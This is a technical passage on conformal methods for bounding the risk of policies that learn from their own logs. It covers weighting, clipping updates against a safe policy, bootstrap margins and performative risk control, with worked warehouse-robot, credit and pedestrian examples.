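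The following table gives the chance that the last draw was an a, with the policies held fixed. The second log is ten times as long as the first. It has ten episodes from each policy, and ten of the thirty are a's.

| Weights | 3 episodes | 30 episodes | Guarantee that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 4.8% | 8.7% | Per-episode coverage of at least 1 − alpha |
| Last step only | 11.1% | 11.1% | None at a fixed depth |
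| Mixture of past policies | 6.3% | 10.7% | None, unless one fixed policy collected the log |
| Sinkhorn scaling | 9.2% | 9.2% | None for coverage; a bound on risk as the log grows |

Sinkhorn scaling gives nearly twice the exact value with three episodes but is half a percentage point off with thirty. Guo and colleagues report that the method's error was small in their tests. The risk bound in the last row holds with high probability in the limit of many rounds, and they separately analyze how an error in the weights affects it.

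A weaker guarantee holds for all three approximations, provided their weights don't depend on the order in which the episodes arrived. The coverage lost is at most the average, over logs, of the total variation distance between the approximate and exact weights. For the 30-episode log, that distance is 2.4 percentage points for the last step alone, 2.0 for the mixture and 0.5 for Sinkhorn scaling. The owner can't compute the distance in a real application, where the exact weights are unknown, but an engineer can check it on small simulated logs.

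The mixture and the Sinkhorn table include only policies that ran. Both approximate the 5% from the first calculation rather than the 10% from the second. They are therefore better suited to episodes that the training script never used.

### Coverage in experiments

Coverage with the one-round weights matched the theorem in experiments by Fannjiang and colleagues, who used brightness measurements for all 8,192 combinations of the 13 differences between two fluorescent proteins. They trained a model on 96 to 384 random sequences and then drew a new sequence, favouring those with high predicted brightness. Across settings of 2,000 trials each, coverage for blue fluorescence never exceeded 92.4% against a target of 90%, so the sets were hardly wider than necessary. But with little training data and a strong preference for bright sequences, many sets spanned the whole range of brightness in the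 data.

They found a similar pattern for the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, using data splitting and 10,000 calibration sequences. Coverage stayed very close to 90% at every setting, but at the most aggressive setting more than 17% of the sets were infinite. An infinite set always covers the outcome, so the finite sets must have covered it only about 88% of the time.

In the fluorescence experiments, the ordinary weights, which ignore the feedback, did not make the sets too small. They often gave larger sets than the feedback weights, whereas with lucky fast grips they give smaller ones. The two methods agreed more closely with more training data and a weaker preference for high predictions, because a single episode then has less influence on the next distribution.

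Prinster and colleagues tested the approximate weights, which lack the exact guarantee, in many-round experiments. They ran five rounds of protein design, starting from 32 sequences, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Weights that permuted the last two steps kept coverage above the target in every round. Coverage with the one-round weights fell below the target in rounds two to four, and unweighted conformal prediction also lost coverage. In a ten-round version with a neural network and data splitting, weights with depths of three and four met the target and gave nearly the same results, but some prediction sets were infinite.

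The same paper also covers active learning, in which a model selects the measurements it is most uncertain about. Over 70 steps, averaged over 350 runs, depth-three weights maintained the target coverage on every dataset. Unweighted sets, one-round weights and adaptive conformal inference all lost coverage. These results are encouraging for small depths, but the simulations had the exact probability of every query, and the relationship between inputs and outcomes never changed.

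The evidence for black-box optimization, the search for the best input to an unknown function, is looser. Stanton and colleagues use approximate weights and find that coverage at the chosen queries often improves considerably without slowing the search. Their example starts from eight measurements and uses a miss rate of 1/√8, or about 35%, so a log that small is unlikely to help much if the owner needs 90% coverage.

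### What the log has to contain

The ordinary weights need the propensity of each logged action, recorded when the policy chose it. The mixture and Sinkhorn weights also need the probability that each other policy in the sequence would have given that action, so the owner has to keep every policy version runnable. Exact weights with feedback require a training script that can be rerun on altered logs.

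The logging policy must also choose at random. If it always used the gentle grip on glass, the log contains no examples of the fast grip on glass, and no weight can fix that. Overlap requires that the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. Without it, the ordinary ratio divides by zero, and the permutation weights put all the weight on the next episode, so the prediction set is infinite.

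The overlap needed depends on the largest weight. The set is infinite whenever the next episode's own share of the total weight exceeds alpha. For alpha = 0.1 and an own weight of w, the logged weights must add up to at least 9w. They average about 1 each, so a fast grip with a weight of 3 needs about 27 episodes, compared with 9 for the plain method. If the old policy gave every action a probability of at least 5%, no weight can exceed 20, and about 180 episodes are enough for a finite bound. That bound may still be just the largest cost in the log. The owner can also limit the new policy so that no weight gets too large, but using these weights to choose a policy brings back the selection problem, which needs its own correction.

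A common summary of the loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The 80 gentle episodes each have weight 0.5 and the 20 fast episodes each have weight 3, so the effective sample size is 100² / (80 × 0.25 + 20 × 9) = 10,000/200 = 50. The 100 old episodes therefore provide about as much information as 50 episodes from the new policy.

The effective sample size can be badly misleading when an action is missing from the log. Suppose the old policy used a third grip 1% of the time and the new one uses it half the time. There is a 37% chance that 99 logged episodes contain no such grip. All the logged weights are then equal, and the effective sample size is 99, the maximum, even though the log has no data on that grip. When the robot chooses the third grip, the conformal calculation gives that episode a weight of 50, which is half of the total, and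 the bound is infinite. An engineer should therefore check the largest possible weight as well as the effective sample size.

### Long episodes

So far, each episode has been a single decision. If a job involves 50 decisions, the importance weight of the episode is the product of 50 ratios. A ratio of 1.2 at each step looks like a small update, but over 50 steps it gives a weight of 1.2^50, or about 9,100. The rejection rule of Wan and colleagues would then keep about one logged episode in 9,100. A method that has to allow for the largest weight in advance would need about 82,000 episodes for a finite bound.

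That is the extreme case, in which every decision goes the same way. Suppose instead that the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses the first with probability 0.6. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, which partly cancel when multiplied over an episode. Over 50 decisions, the effective sample size falls on average by a factor of 1.04 to the power 50, or about 7, so 1,000 episodes give an effective sample size of about 140. If the probability instead rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the factor is nearly 5 million, and no realistic log contains enough episodes.

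Only decisions where the two policies differ affect the product of ratios. If an update changes the grip probabilities for glass alone, and a job includes at most two glass items, ratios of up to 1.2 give a weight of at most 1.44. Weighting by outcome, as Taufiq and colleagues do, also tends to avoid extreme weights, because it averages over all the action sequences that could have led to the same outcome. But the engineer then needs a model of how 50 decisions together determine the damage, and an error in that model reduces the coverage.

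## Limiting how far each update may move the policy

Reweighting takes the updated policy as given and computes a bound for it from older episodes. If the update has moved the policy too far, a few episodes carry nearly all the weight and the bound becomes infinite. An engineer can avoid this by limiting the update before the robot acts on it. The engineer deploys the version of the new policy that is furthest from the old one among those whose risk can still be certified from the log.

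Many training methods already limit each update, for example by penalizing a policy for moving away from its predecessor. But developers can't work out from the strength of the penalty how often a robot will drop a load. They usually try several strengths and watch the results, which can mean running unsafe policies to find a safe one. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues instead have the owner set the tolerated risk, alpha, and use a calibration step to calculate how far the policy may move.

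### Clipping the new policy

The method needs a safe policy, meaning one whose risk the owner knows to be at most alpha. For each action, the engineer compares the new policy's probability with the safe policy's. Where the ratio exceeds a limit, beta, the engineer cuts the new probability down to beta times the safe one, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

clipped probability ∝ min(new probability, beta × safe probability)

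Suppose the safe policy uses the gentle grip in 90% of jobs and the fast grip in 10%, and training has produced a policy that uses each in half the jobs. The robot drops the load in 2% of jobs with the gentle grip and in 30% with the fast one. The loss is 1 for a drop and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the chance of a drop. The owner tolerates a risk of 10%. The safe policy has a risk of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, and the new one has a risk of 16%.

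With beta = 2, the gentle grip keeps its probability of 0.5, because that is below 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The fast grip's probability falls from 0.5 to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The two probabilities add up to 0.7, so the clipped policy uses the gentle grip with probability 5/7 and the fast grip with probability 2/7. Its risk is 5/7 × 2% + 2/7 × 30% = 10%, exactly what the owner tolerates.

| Beta | Share of fast grips | Risk |
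|---|---|---|
| 5/9 or less | 10% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 17% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 29% | 10% |
| 3 | 38% | 12.5% |
| 5 or more | 50% | 16% |

In the top row of the table, the robot follows the safe policy, and in the bottom row it follows the new policy unchanged. The final ratio between the two policies differs somewhat from beta. With beta = 2, the robot uses the fast grip 2.9 times as often as before, because rescaling raises both probabilities.

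### Acting on the clipped policy

With only two grips to choose from, rescaling the clipped probabilities takes a single division. A language model has too many possible answers to add up their clipped probabilities, so Prinster and colleagues use rejection sampling. The program draws an action from the new policy and divides its probability under that policy by its probability under the safe policy. If this ratio is below the limit, beta, the program accepts the action. Otherwise it accepts with probability beta divided by the ratio, and draws again if it rejects.

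In the example, the program accepts every gentle grip and 40% of the fast ones. Out of 100 draws from the new policy, it keeps 50 gentle and 20 fast grips, which gives the same 5/7 and 2/7. The program could instead draw from the safe policy, keeping every fast grip and 28% of the gentle ones, but it would keep only 35 draws in 100. Drawing from the new policy discards fewer draws whenever beta is above 1.

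Because all of this happens when the policy acts, the owner can change alpha without retraining. The method also works on whole sequences, such as complete answers that a language model can write and then discard. A robot that chooses each movement in response to what it has just seen can't discard a job halfway through, so it would need a way to clip each decision separately.

### Searching from the safe end

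The owner doesn't know the drop rates, only a log of jobs under the safe policy. For any given beta, the engineer can weight each logged job by the ratio of its action's clipped probability to its safe probability, and average the losses. The next job also needs a weight, but nobody knows yet which grip it will use or how it will end. The method assumes the worst on both counts. It gives the next job the largest weight any action could have, and the largest possible loss, B, which is 1 here:

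estimated risk = (sum of weight × loss over the log + largest weight × B) / (sum of weights over the log + largest weight)

The search begins at the smallest beta, which reproduces the safe policy, and raises beta until the estimate exceeds alpha. The robot then uses the last beta whose estimate did not exceed alpha, or the safe policy if there is none.

Suppose the log has 90 gentle jobs, with two drops in total, and 10 fast jobs, with three. At beta = 1, each gentle job has a weight of 0.93 and each fast job 1.67, and the estimate is 8.4%. At beta = 2, the estimate is 12.7%, which is too high. The search stops at a beta of about 1.34, where the robot uses the fast grip in 21% of jobs and has a true risk of 7.9%. If the log is ten times as long, with 18 drops in gentle jobs and 30 in fast ones, the search reaches 1.91, where the robot uses the fast grip in 28% of jobs and has a true risk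 of 9.8%. The allowance for the unseen job therefore has little effect once the log has a few hundred jobs.

The direction of the search matters when there are many actions, because the estimated risk may not rise steadily with beta. Suppose the estimate is above alpha at beta = 2 but below it at beta = 4, because beta = 4 favours an action that happened to go well in the log. A search for the largest beta that passes would choose 4, but the search from the safe end stops before 2.

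Every night's policy is compared with the original safe policy in the same way, so changes can't add up unnoticed over a month of updates. The log also improves as the robot learns, because it contains more fast grips. After 1,000 jobs under the safe policy and another 1,000 at beta = 2, fast grips make up about 19% of the log, up from 10%. If the engineer treats the past policies as one mixture, the weight of a fast grip falls from 2.9 to 1.5.

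### The guarantee and its extra term

Prinster and colleagues prove the following bound on the next episode's expected loss:

E[L] ≤ alpha + max(alpha, B − alpha) × epsilon

Epsilon measures how stable the search is. It is the average relative change in the selected beta when a different episode, counting the next one, is left out of the calibration. With alpha = 0.1 and B = 1, the factor in front of epsilon is 0.9, so an epsilon of 0.05 raises the bound from 10% to 14.5%. Guo and colleagues summarize the bound as alpha, but the theorem includes the epsilon term.

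The extra term can matter when a log has few risky actions. In the 100-job log, if one of the three dropped fast loads had arrived intact, the search would have reached a beta about 50% higher (2.05 instead of 1.34). In the 1,000-job log, one fewer drop would have raised beta by only 5%. Most exchanges replace one uneventful gentle job with another and change nothing, so epsilon is much smaller than either figure.

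A small change in beta must also change the policy only slightly, and clipping ensures this. If beta changes by 1%, no action's probability changes by more than about 1%. The engineer can check this without knowing how the warehouse responds, because it depends only on the policy's own probabilities.

The theorem assumes that losses are bounded and that no policy rules out an action that another might take. An engineer can ensure the second condition by mixing a little of the safe policy into each new one. The theorem also requires the exact permutation weights, which soon become impossible to compute as updates accumulate. Prinster and colleagues' experiments instead use the mixture approximation and estimate the largest weight from a sample of actions, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover those experiments.

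### When the loss itself has a setting

An engineer can use the same search to adjust the output of a fixed policy. For example, a program might delete claims from a medical answer when its confidence in them falls below a threshold. Conformal risk control, a 2024 method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, chooses such a threshold so that the expected loss stays below alpha, assuming that a stricter threshold never raises the loss.

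The share of false claims among those kept breaks this assumption because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If an answer contains one true and one false claim, a stricter threshold may delete the true one and raise the false share from 50% to 100%. Prinster and colleagues therefore propose generalized conformal risk control, which starts at the strictest setting and loosens it until the first failure. The expected loss is then at most alpha + K × epsilon, where K is the most the loss can change per unit of the setting and epsilon is the average change in the selected setting when one episode replaces another.

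The extra term is not just an artefact of the proof. Prinster and colleagues construct a case in which the search fails without it. With alpha = 0.1 and a maximum loss of 0.15, their three episodes have these losses:

| Episode | Setting 1 (boldest) | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 (safest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.075 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

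Two of the three episodes are calibration data, and the third is the next episode. A setting passes if the two calibration losses add up to at most 0.15. If A comes next, every setting passes and the search continues to setting 1, where A has a loss of 0.15. If B comes next, the search stops at setting 2, and if C comes next, it stops at setting 3. The next episode has the maximum loss in all three cases, so the expected loss is 50% above alpha.

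If K is known, the engineer can run the search at a level strict enough to offset the extra term, which keeps the expected loss at or below alpha. Prinster and colleagues say an analogous correction works for policy control.

Tests of the generalized method used medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which GPT-4o had split into separate claims. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims stayed at or below every target tested. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. One alternative replaces each answer's loss with the worst loss at any stricter setting, which restores the assumption behind the original method but is much more cautious.

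### Experiments with policies that change

The active-learning experiments, in which a model picks its own training records, used datasets on robot-arm movements, aircraft-wing noise and healthcare use. Prinster and colleagues added an artificial constraint that marked unusual records as off limits. This worked against the learner's goal, because a learner that seeks uncertainty tends to pick those records. Clipping kept the violation rate at the 20% target while the prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without any limit.

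The sequence-optimization experiment is closer to a policy that learns from its own outcomes. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a synthetic function that imitates protein design scored them. Some sequences are infeasible, much as some designed proteins can't be produced. After each round, the researchers trained the model further on the newly scored sequences. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Clipping kept it near the level the user had chosen, and the best score still improved over the rounds.

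Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final scores than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences. But a 60% tolerance suits only settings where a failure just wastes a test, so the result is little evidence of whether a robot limited to a 10% drop rate could learn as fast as an unrestricted one.

In a third experiment, an optimizer searched for the best point on a two-dimensional surface and was allowed to violate constraints in up to 40% of cases. An existing constrained optimization method exceeded that limit at each of three settings. The same method with clipping stayed well below the limit and found points that were about as good or slightly better. In all of these experiments, the constraints stayed fixed and the researchers could compute the policies' probabilities, so the results don't show how well clipping works when either condition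 fails.

### A safe average can hide risky choices

Like plain per-episode coverage, this guarantee is an average over calibration logs. Take the 100-job log again, with two drops in the 90 gentle jobs, and let the number of drops in the ten fast jobs vary by chance:

| Drops in 10 fast jobs | Chance | Selected beta | Share of fast grips | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5 (no clipping) | 50% | 16.0% |
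| 1 | 12% | 4.3 | 46% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 23% | 2.0 | 29% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 27% | 1.3 | 21% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.0 | 17% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.8 | 14% | 5.8% |
| 6 or more | 5% | 0.7 or less | 12% or less | 5.3% or less |

The average risk is 8.9%, which is within the tolerance. Without the allowance for the unseen job, the same search would average 10.8%. But the search selects more aggressive policies when the log happens to be favorable, and the selected policy's risk is above 10% in 38% of cases and about 15% or higher in 15% of cases.

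Guo and colleagues aim for the stronger guarantee that the selected policy's risk exceeds alpha with probability at most delta. They add a safety margin to every estimate, large enough that, with probability 1 − delta, every candidate's true risk lies below its estimate plus the margin. Because this holds for all the candidates at once, the engineer can choose any candidate that passes, such as the one with the highest reward, without weakening the guarantee. If none passes, the robot runs the safe policy.

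The right margin depends on how far the estimates tend to fall below the true risks, which nobody can observe. Resampling the log, as an ordinary bootstrap does, would destroy the order in which the policies and outcomes influenced each other. Guo and colleagues instead leave the episodes in place and add random noise to their contributions:

1. For each candidate, estimate the risk with Sinkhorn weights, which approximate the exact permutation weights. Include a provisional next episode with the maximum loss.
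2. For each episode, multiply its weight by the difference between its loss and the estimated risk. This is the episode's contribution to the error.
3. Draw a random number from a standard normal distribution for each episode, multiply the contributions by these numbers and add them up. Use the same random numbers for every candidate.
4. Record the largest total among the candidates.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 2,000, and take the value that a share delta of the recorded totals exceed. This is the margin.

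Using the same random numbers for all candidates preserves the similarity between neighbouring ones, whose errors tend to be in the same direction. Testing 40 candidates separately requires limiting each to a failure probability of delta/40, which is usually more cautious than necessary.

With the 1,000-job log, delta = 0.1 and ordinary ratios as weights, the margin is about 3 percentage points. The robot can then use the fast grip in about 17% of jobs, with a risk of about 7%. Under conformal policy control, it can use the fast grip in 28% of jobs, with a risk of 9.8%. With the 100-job log, the margin is more than 10 points, so no candidate passes and the robot stays with the safe policy.

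The same margin applies to every candidate, and the candidate with the noisiest estimate largely determines how big the margin is. If the engineer rules out any beta above 2 in advance, the margin for the 1,000-job log shrinks to about 2 points, and the share of fast grips rises to 21%. It therefore helps to leave out candidates that have no realistic chance of passing.

### The bootstrap's guarantee is a limit

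Guo and colleagues prove that the failure probability falls to delta or below as the number of rounds goes to infinity, but they don't bound it for any particular round. The guarantee also applies to each round separately rather than to all rounds together. With delta = 0.1 and an update every night, the risk could exceed alpha on three nights a month, even if the limiting bound held every night.

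The proof also requires the average squared distance between the policies that collected the data and some fixed reference policy to shrink to zero. A robot that learns one warehouse and then changes little may satisfy this, but one that keeps adapting to a changing catalogue of goods does not. Every policy must also give every action at least some fixed minimum probability, and the distributions of situations and of losses for each action must stay the same throughout.

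The Sinkhorn approximation adds a further error. In a test with five rounds of ten episodes, the approximate weights differed from the exact ones by 0.0013 in total variation. Guo and colleagues show how to adjust for this error by raising the margin, but their algorithm omits the adjustment. With 2,000 bootstrap draws, their formula would add just under 2 percentage points in this test, although the weights were nearly right.

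### How the bootstrap performed

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, but the policy learned from its own data in only two of them.

One learning task was breast cancer diagnosis, framed as a series of single decisions. The policy had to keep the share of missed cancers below 4%, starting from 50 samples and adding 20 per round. The version for expected risk kept the average share below the limit from the start, while methods that used ordinary importance weights or adjusted a threshold after each outcome needed more data to do so. The bootstrap version had an even lower risk. In the other learning task, a policy picked one of six stocks and had to avoid the worst one at least 90% of the time. The bootstrap version earned about as much as the alternatives at a lower risk.

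The question-answering test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could decline to answer. The aim was to keep errors below 10% of the answered questions, with delta = 0.2. The researchers replayed 11 saved versions of the model from an earlier training run, so the calibration data did not influence the policy. The bootstrap method met the target in every round but produced fewer correct answers than the less cautious methods. A method that tests each candidate separately and assumes unchanging data also met the target when it started with 512 or 1,024 examples from the initial model. With 4,096, it failed in later rounds because a larger share of its data came from the initial model, which was no longer in use.

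This test doesn't fully match the theorem, which requires a minimum probability for every action. The program blocks answers that score below a threshold, so their probability is zero.

The fourth task was filtering medical claims from the dataset Prinster and colleagues used, with a fixed filter and no change in the data. Over 1,000 random splits, the bootstrap kept the share of false claims at or below each target and also met the high-probability requirement. Generalized conformal risk control was less cautious but missed that requirement, which it isn't designed to meet. The result supports the margin calculation but doesn't show whether the method works for a policy that keeps learning.

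The comparison with conformal policy control is also incomplete, because Guo and colleagues used its rule for selecting a candidate but left out the clipping against the safe policy. Their results therefore compare only two ways of choosing from the same list of candidates.

### What both methods take as given

Both methods need a safe policy to fall back on, and the owner can trust the guarantee only as far as the evidence shows that this policy is safe. Prinster and colleagues say that any existing policy will do if its risk is at most alpha, and that an owner who knows little can choose a higher alpha. In the warehouse, the natural choice is a version that has run unchanged for a while. Five drops in 100 jobs suggest a risk below 10%, but a policy with a true risk of 10% would have five or fewer drops about 6% of the time.

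Both methods also need the action probabilities, as any reweighting does. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, but a planner that always takes the path with the best score has no useful probabilities to record. Estimating the ratios from data would void the guarantee.

Finally, both methods assume a stable environment. If the packers start using less padding, the logged losses are out of date for the safe policy as well as for every candidate, so the fallback may exceed the tolerated risk.

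## Allowing for an environment that reacts to the policy

If the packers' habits depend on what the robot does, old episodes are not enough to calibrate a bound. The owner needs new episodes after each update and a limit on how strongly the packers can react to the next update.

### A map from policies to outcomes

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced a framework for this problem called performative prediction. It is based on a distribution map, which assigns to each policy the distribution of situations and outcomes that results from deploying it. If two policies are a distance d apart, their distributions are at most L × d apart, where L is a sensitivity constant.

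When an update changes only the policy's actions, the engineer can compute the new distribution from the logged probabilities. If the environment also reacts, the engineer can't compute the distribution and has to deploy the policy to find out what it is.

Many systems retrain on each new batch of data, so the framework also describes where repeated retraining can settle. A policy is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. Suppose the owner posts a forecast of the share of loads that will break, and the packers take less care when the forecast is high because they expect breakages anyway. The true share is 5% plus half the forecast, so L is 0.5. Every night the script sets the forecast to that day's share. Starting from 5%, the forecast rises to 7.5%, 8.75% and 9.4%, and approaches 10%, which is stable because a 10% forecast leads to 10% of loads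 breaking.

With L = 0.9, the stable forecast is 50%, and the forecast closes only a tenth of the remaining gap each night. With L = 1, the forecast rises by 5 points every night until every load breaks. In general, the convergence condition is on the sensitivity multiplied by a ratio that depends on the shape of the training loss, which is 1 for squared error in this example.

A stable policy isn't necessarily a good one. A forecast of zero would keep breakages at 5%, although it would be wrong every day.

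### Small steps with an allowance for the reaction

The method of Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, keeps the model fixed and adjusts a single setting, lambda, on its output. A higher lambda is more cautious, and the most cautious value causes no loss at all. The engineer starts there, lowers lambda in steps, and collects n fresh episodes after each step. The next value is the smallest lambda for which

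loss at lambda on the latest episodes + confidence width + tau × (current lambda − lambda) ≤ alpha

The confidence width allows for chance error in the measured loss. The last term, the guard, allows for the environment's reaction to the step.

Suppose lambda is the share of loads that the robot leaves to a person. The robot breaks 30% of the loads it takes, and each breakage has a loss of 1, so the average loss is 0.3 × (1 − lambda). Let alpha be 0.2, the width 0.05 and tau 0.5. Starting from lambda = 1, the condition is 0.8 × (1 − lambda) + 0.05 ≤ 0.2, which gives lambda = 0.81. The next values are 0.70 and 0.62, and the sequence approaches 0.5. At 0.5, the loss of 0.15 and the width of 0.05 add up to alpha, and the guard is zero because lambda no longer changes.

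Without the guard, the engineer would go straight from 1 to 0.5. That would be fine if the packers didn't react. Suppose instead that they use less padding as the robot takes over more of the work, and that every extra 10 percentage points of the robot's share raises its breakage rate by 5 points. At lambda = 0.5 the robot would then break 55% of the loads it takes, and the risk would be 27.5%. The procedure never raises lambda again, so it would stay there. With the guard, and with measured losses equal to their expected values, it goes as follows:

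| Round | Lambda if the packers don't react | Lambda if they do | Risk if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 11.9% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 13.9% |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.68 | 15% |

The risk after a step is at most the risk of the new setting under the old behaviour plus gamma times the step size, where gamma is the sensitivity constant for losses. The update rule keeps the first term at or below alpha minus tau times the step size, so the total can't exceed alpha if tau is at least gamma. In the warehouse, gamma is 0.5, so a tau of 0.5 is just enough.

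Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the risk stays at or below alpha in every round. This is stronger than the guarantee that Guo and colleagues prove for their bootstrap, which covers each round separately. The method achieves it by dividing delta by the largest number of rounds that could occur. The engineer also chooses how far below alpha the final risk may end up, and the procedure stops when a step is smaller than

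(permitted shortfall − 2 × confidence width) / (2 × tau)

With a permitted shortfall of 0.15, the robot's procedure stops at the first step below 0.05, so it takes at most 20 rounds. If the packers don't react, it stops after four rounds, at lambda = 0.58 and a risk of 12.7%. With delta = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a width of 0.05 with about 1,200 episodes per round. Li and colleagues use sharper bounds in practice.

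The method assumes that the fresh episodes already show the environment's reaction. If the packers take a month to change their habits but the engineer collects episodes for only a week, the measured losses match the column without a reaction. Lambda falls towards 0.5, and a month later the risk is close to 27.5%, even though tau was large enough.

The method also requires that the loss never increases as lambda increases and that the model stays fixed. Retraining the whole policy every night changes the model, so the engineer would have to start again from the safe end of lambda's range each time.

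### The credit-default test

Li and colleagues tested the method on public credit records. A classifier estimated each applicant's probability of a serious delinquency. The lender accepted an application automatically if the estimate was below 1 − lambda and sent the rest to a human reviewer. The loss was 1 for every automatically accepted applicant who became delinquent. In the simulated reaction to this policy, applicants who could get below the cutoff by lowering their estimate by 0.3 did so, but were no less likely to default afterwards.

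Alpha was 0.3, delta was 0.1, and each round used 2,000 applicants. A run counted as a failure if its final risk was above alpha or more than 0.082 below it. The researchers calculated that gamma was at most 1.38. Almost no runs failed with tau at 2 or even at 1, which is below that bound. The failure rate passed 10% only once tau had dropped to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2. The calculated bound therefore seems to be several times larger than necessary.

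The risk limit was also loose. About 43% of the applicants in the test data became delinquent, so an alpha of 0.3 let the lender accept about 70% of them automatically. The experiment is good evidence that the steps and the guard work as the theorem predicts, but it doesn't show how the method performs at the risk levels a real lender would want.

A second test limited the average of the worst 10% of losses. It used 10,000 applicants per round from the original data, in which only 6.4% of applicants were delinquent. The final risks were within the permitted range, but that range was wide (0.13 to 0.25). For this kind of risk, the guard has to be ten times gamma, because a shift in the losses can fall entirely within the worst tenth. An owner who worries more about rare, severe accidents than about average damage therefore needs much smaller steps.

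### Coverage once retraining has settled

Performative Risk Control limits an average loss. Mahrous and Di Pietro instead seek prediction sets with coverage at the stable point. Their procedure retrains repeatedly, each time on data from the latest version. The engineer then freezes the last version, collects fresh episodes under it and computes an ordinary split conformal bound.

Under their transfer theorem, if the frozen version is within a distance epsilon of the stable version, the bound covers outcomes at the stable point with probability at least 1 − alpha − L × epsilon. In the forecasting example, a forecast of 9.4% is about 0.6 points from the stable 10%, so with L = 0.5 the loss of coverage is at most 0.3 points.

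This loss doesn't arise while the frozen version is in use, because the calibration episodes came from that version and the ordinary 90% guarantee applies. The theorem is useful when the policy moves to the stable point after the engineer has set the bound.

When L is at least 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can both guarantee coverage at the stable point in every such environment and give informative sets. Suppose the share of broken loads is always 0.01 percentage points above the forecast, or always 0.01 points below it. At a forecast of 30%, it would take millions of episodes to tell 30.01% from 29.99%, yet retraining pushes the forecast up to almost 100% in the first case and down to almost zero in the second. A useful prediction for the next load at the stable point must be either "breaks" or "arrives intact", but the engineer can't tell which is right, so the only safe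 set contains both.

However, at 0.01 points a night, the forecast would take about 19 years to climb from 30% to nearly 100%. An owner who needs a bound for the next few months can calibrate it on the current version's episodes, regardless of where the forecast ends up. The result is also a worst case over all environments with that sensitivity, so a particular warehouse with L above 1 might cause no trouble.

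### The data cost of a strong reaction

When L is below 1, coverage at the stable point is possible but needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data. In the forecasting example, if the engineer's estimate of the 5% base rate is wrong by 1 point, the stable forecast moves by 2 points when L is 0.5 and by 10 points when L is 0.9. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting a factor of 2 takes 4 times as many episodes, and a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many.

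Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method with informative sets can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Their method achieves the rate when the training loss is smooth and strongly curved. Their more general method can need a factor of 1/(1 − L)³, which is 8 at L = 0.5 and 1,000 at L = 0.9.

In simulations with L up to 0.7, keeping the excess miss rate below 2 points took roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97 episodes. That is about 200 when the environment doesn't react and about 525 at L = 0.5. The increase is about 2.6-fold, rather than the 4-fold that 1/(1 − L)² alone would give, because the 97 episodes don't depend on L.

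They also used the same credit records as Li and colleagues, with applicants who manipulated their features to varying degrees. Sets calibrated on historical data fell well below 90% coverage as the manipulation got stronger. Retraining followed by fresh calibration kept coverage close to 90%, but the intervals were much wider. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retraining towards the stable point, because the baseline also lacked fresh calibration data.

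### The rounds before the stable point

The guarantee covers the final state, but the owner has to run the robot to reach it. With 10,000 episodes in total, the general method takes 14 retraining rounds when L is 0.5 and 88 when it is 0.9. It computes a prediction set only after the last round, so the robot runs without a bound until then.

An engineer can fill this gap by calibrating every version on its own episodes. When the next version goes out, the previous version's coverage bound drops by at most L times the size of the update, by the total-variation argument from the section on choosing a guarantee. In the forecasting example, the first three updates are 2.5, 1.25 and 0.6 points, so with L = 0.5 they lower coverage by at most about 1.3, 0.6 and 0.3 points. Each version has to run long enough to provide a new calibration set.

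This works even for a policy that never settles, about which the transfer theorem says little.

### Widening the margin around a pedestrian

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* gives a guarantee for every round. Its main example is a car that plans a path past a pedestrian, who moves differently depending on how the car drives. The car relies on a fixed prediction of the pedestrian's path and must stay safe as long as the pedestrian remains within some radius of it. Each round has four steps:

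1. Drive the current plan many times. In each run, record the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions.
2. Take a high quantile of these distances, q. This is a valid radius for the current plan.
3. Add beta times the largest change in the car's controls between the current plan and the next one. Beta is the furthest a pedestrian could move from their earlier path per unit of change in the controls.
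4. Find the best plan that is safe against every pedestrian path within the new radius.

The third step depends on the fourth, because the size of the change isn't known until the new plan exists. A computer can search for a radius that satisfies both. A formula is faster, if the engineer also knows how strongly the best plan changes when the radius does. Multiplying that figure by beta gives kappa, the distance the pedestrian might move for each metre of change in the radius. For kappa below 1, the new radius is

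(q + kappa × old radius) / (1 + kappa) if q is at most the old radius

(q − kappa × old radius) / (1 − kappa) if q is larger

Suppose the old radius is 2 metres, q is 0.8 metres and kappa is 0.25. The new radius is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 metres, which is q plus a quarter of the 0.96-metre decrease in the radius. If q stays at 0.8 metres, the next two radii are 0.85 and 0.81 metres. If q then rises to 1 metre, the formula gives about 1.06 metres, which is more than q because increasing the radius also changes the plan and so requires an allowance.

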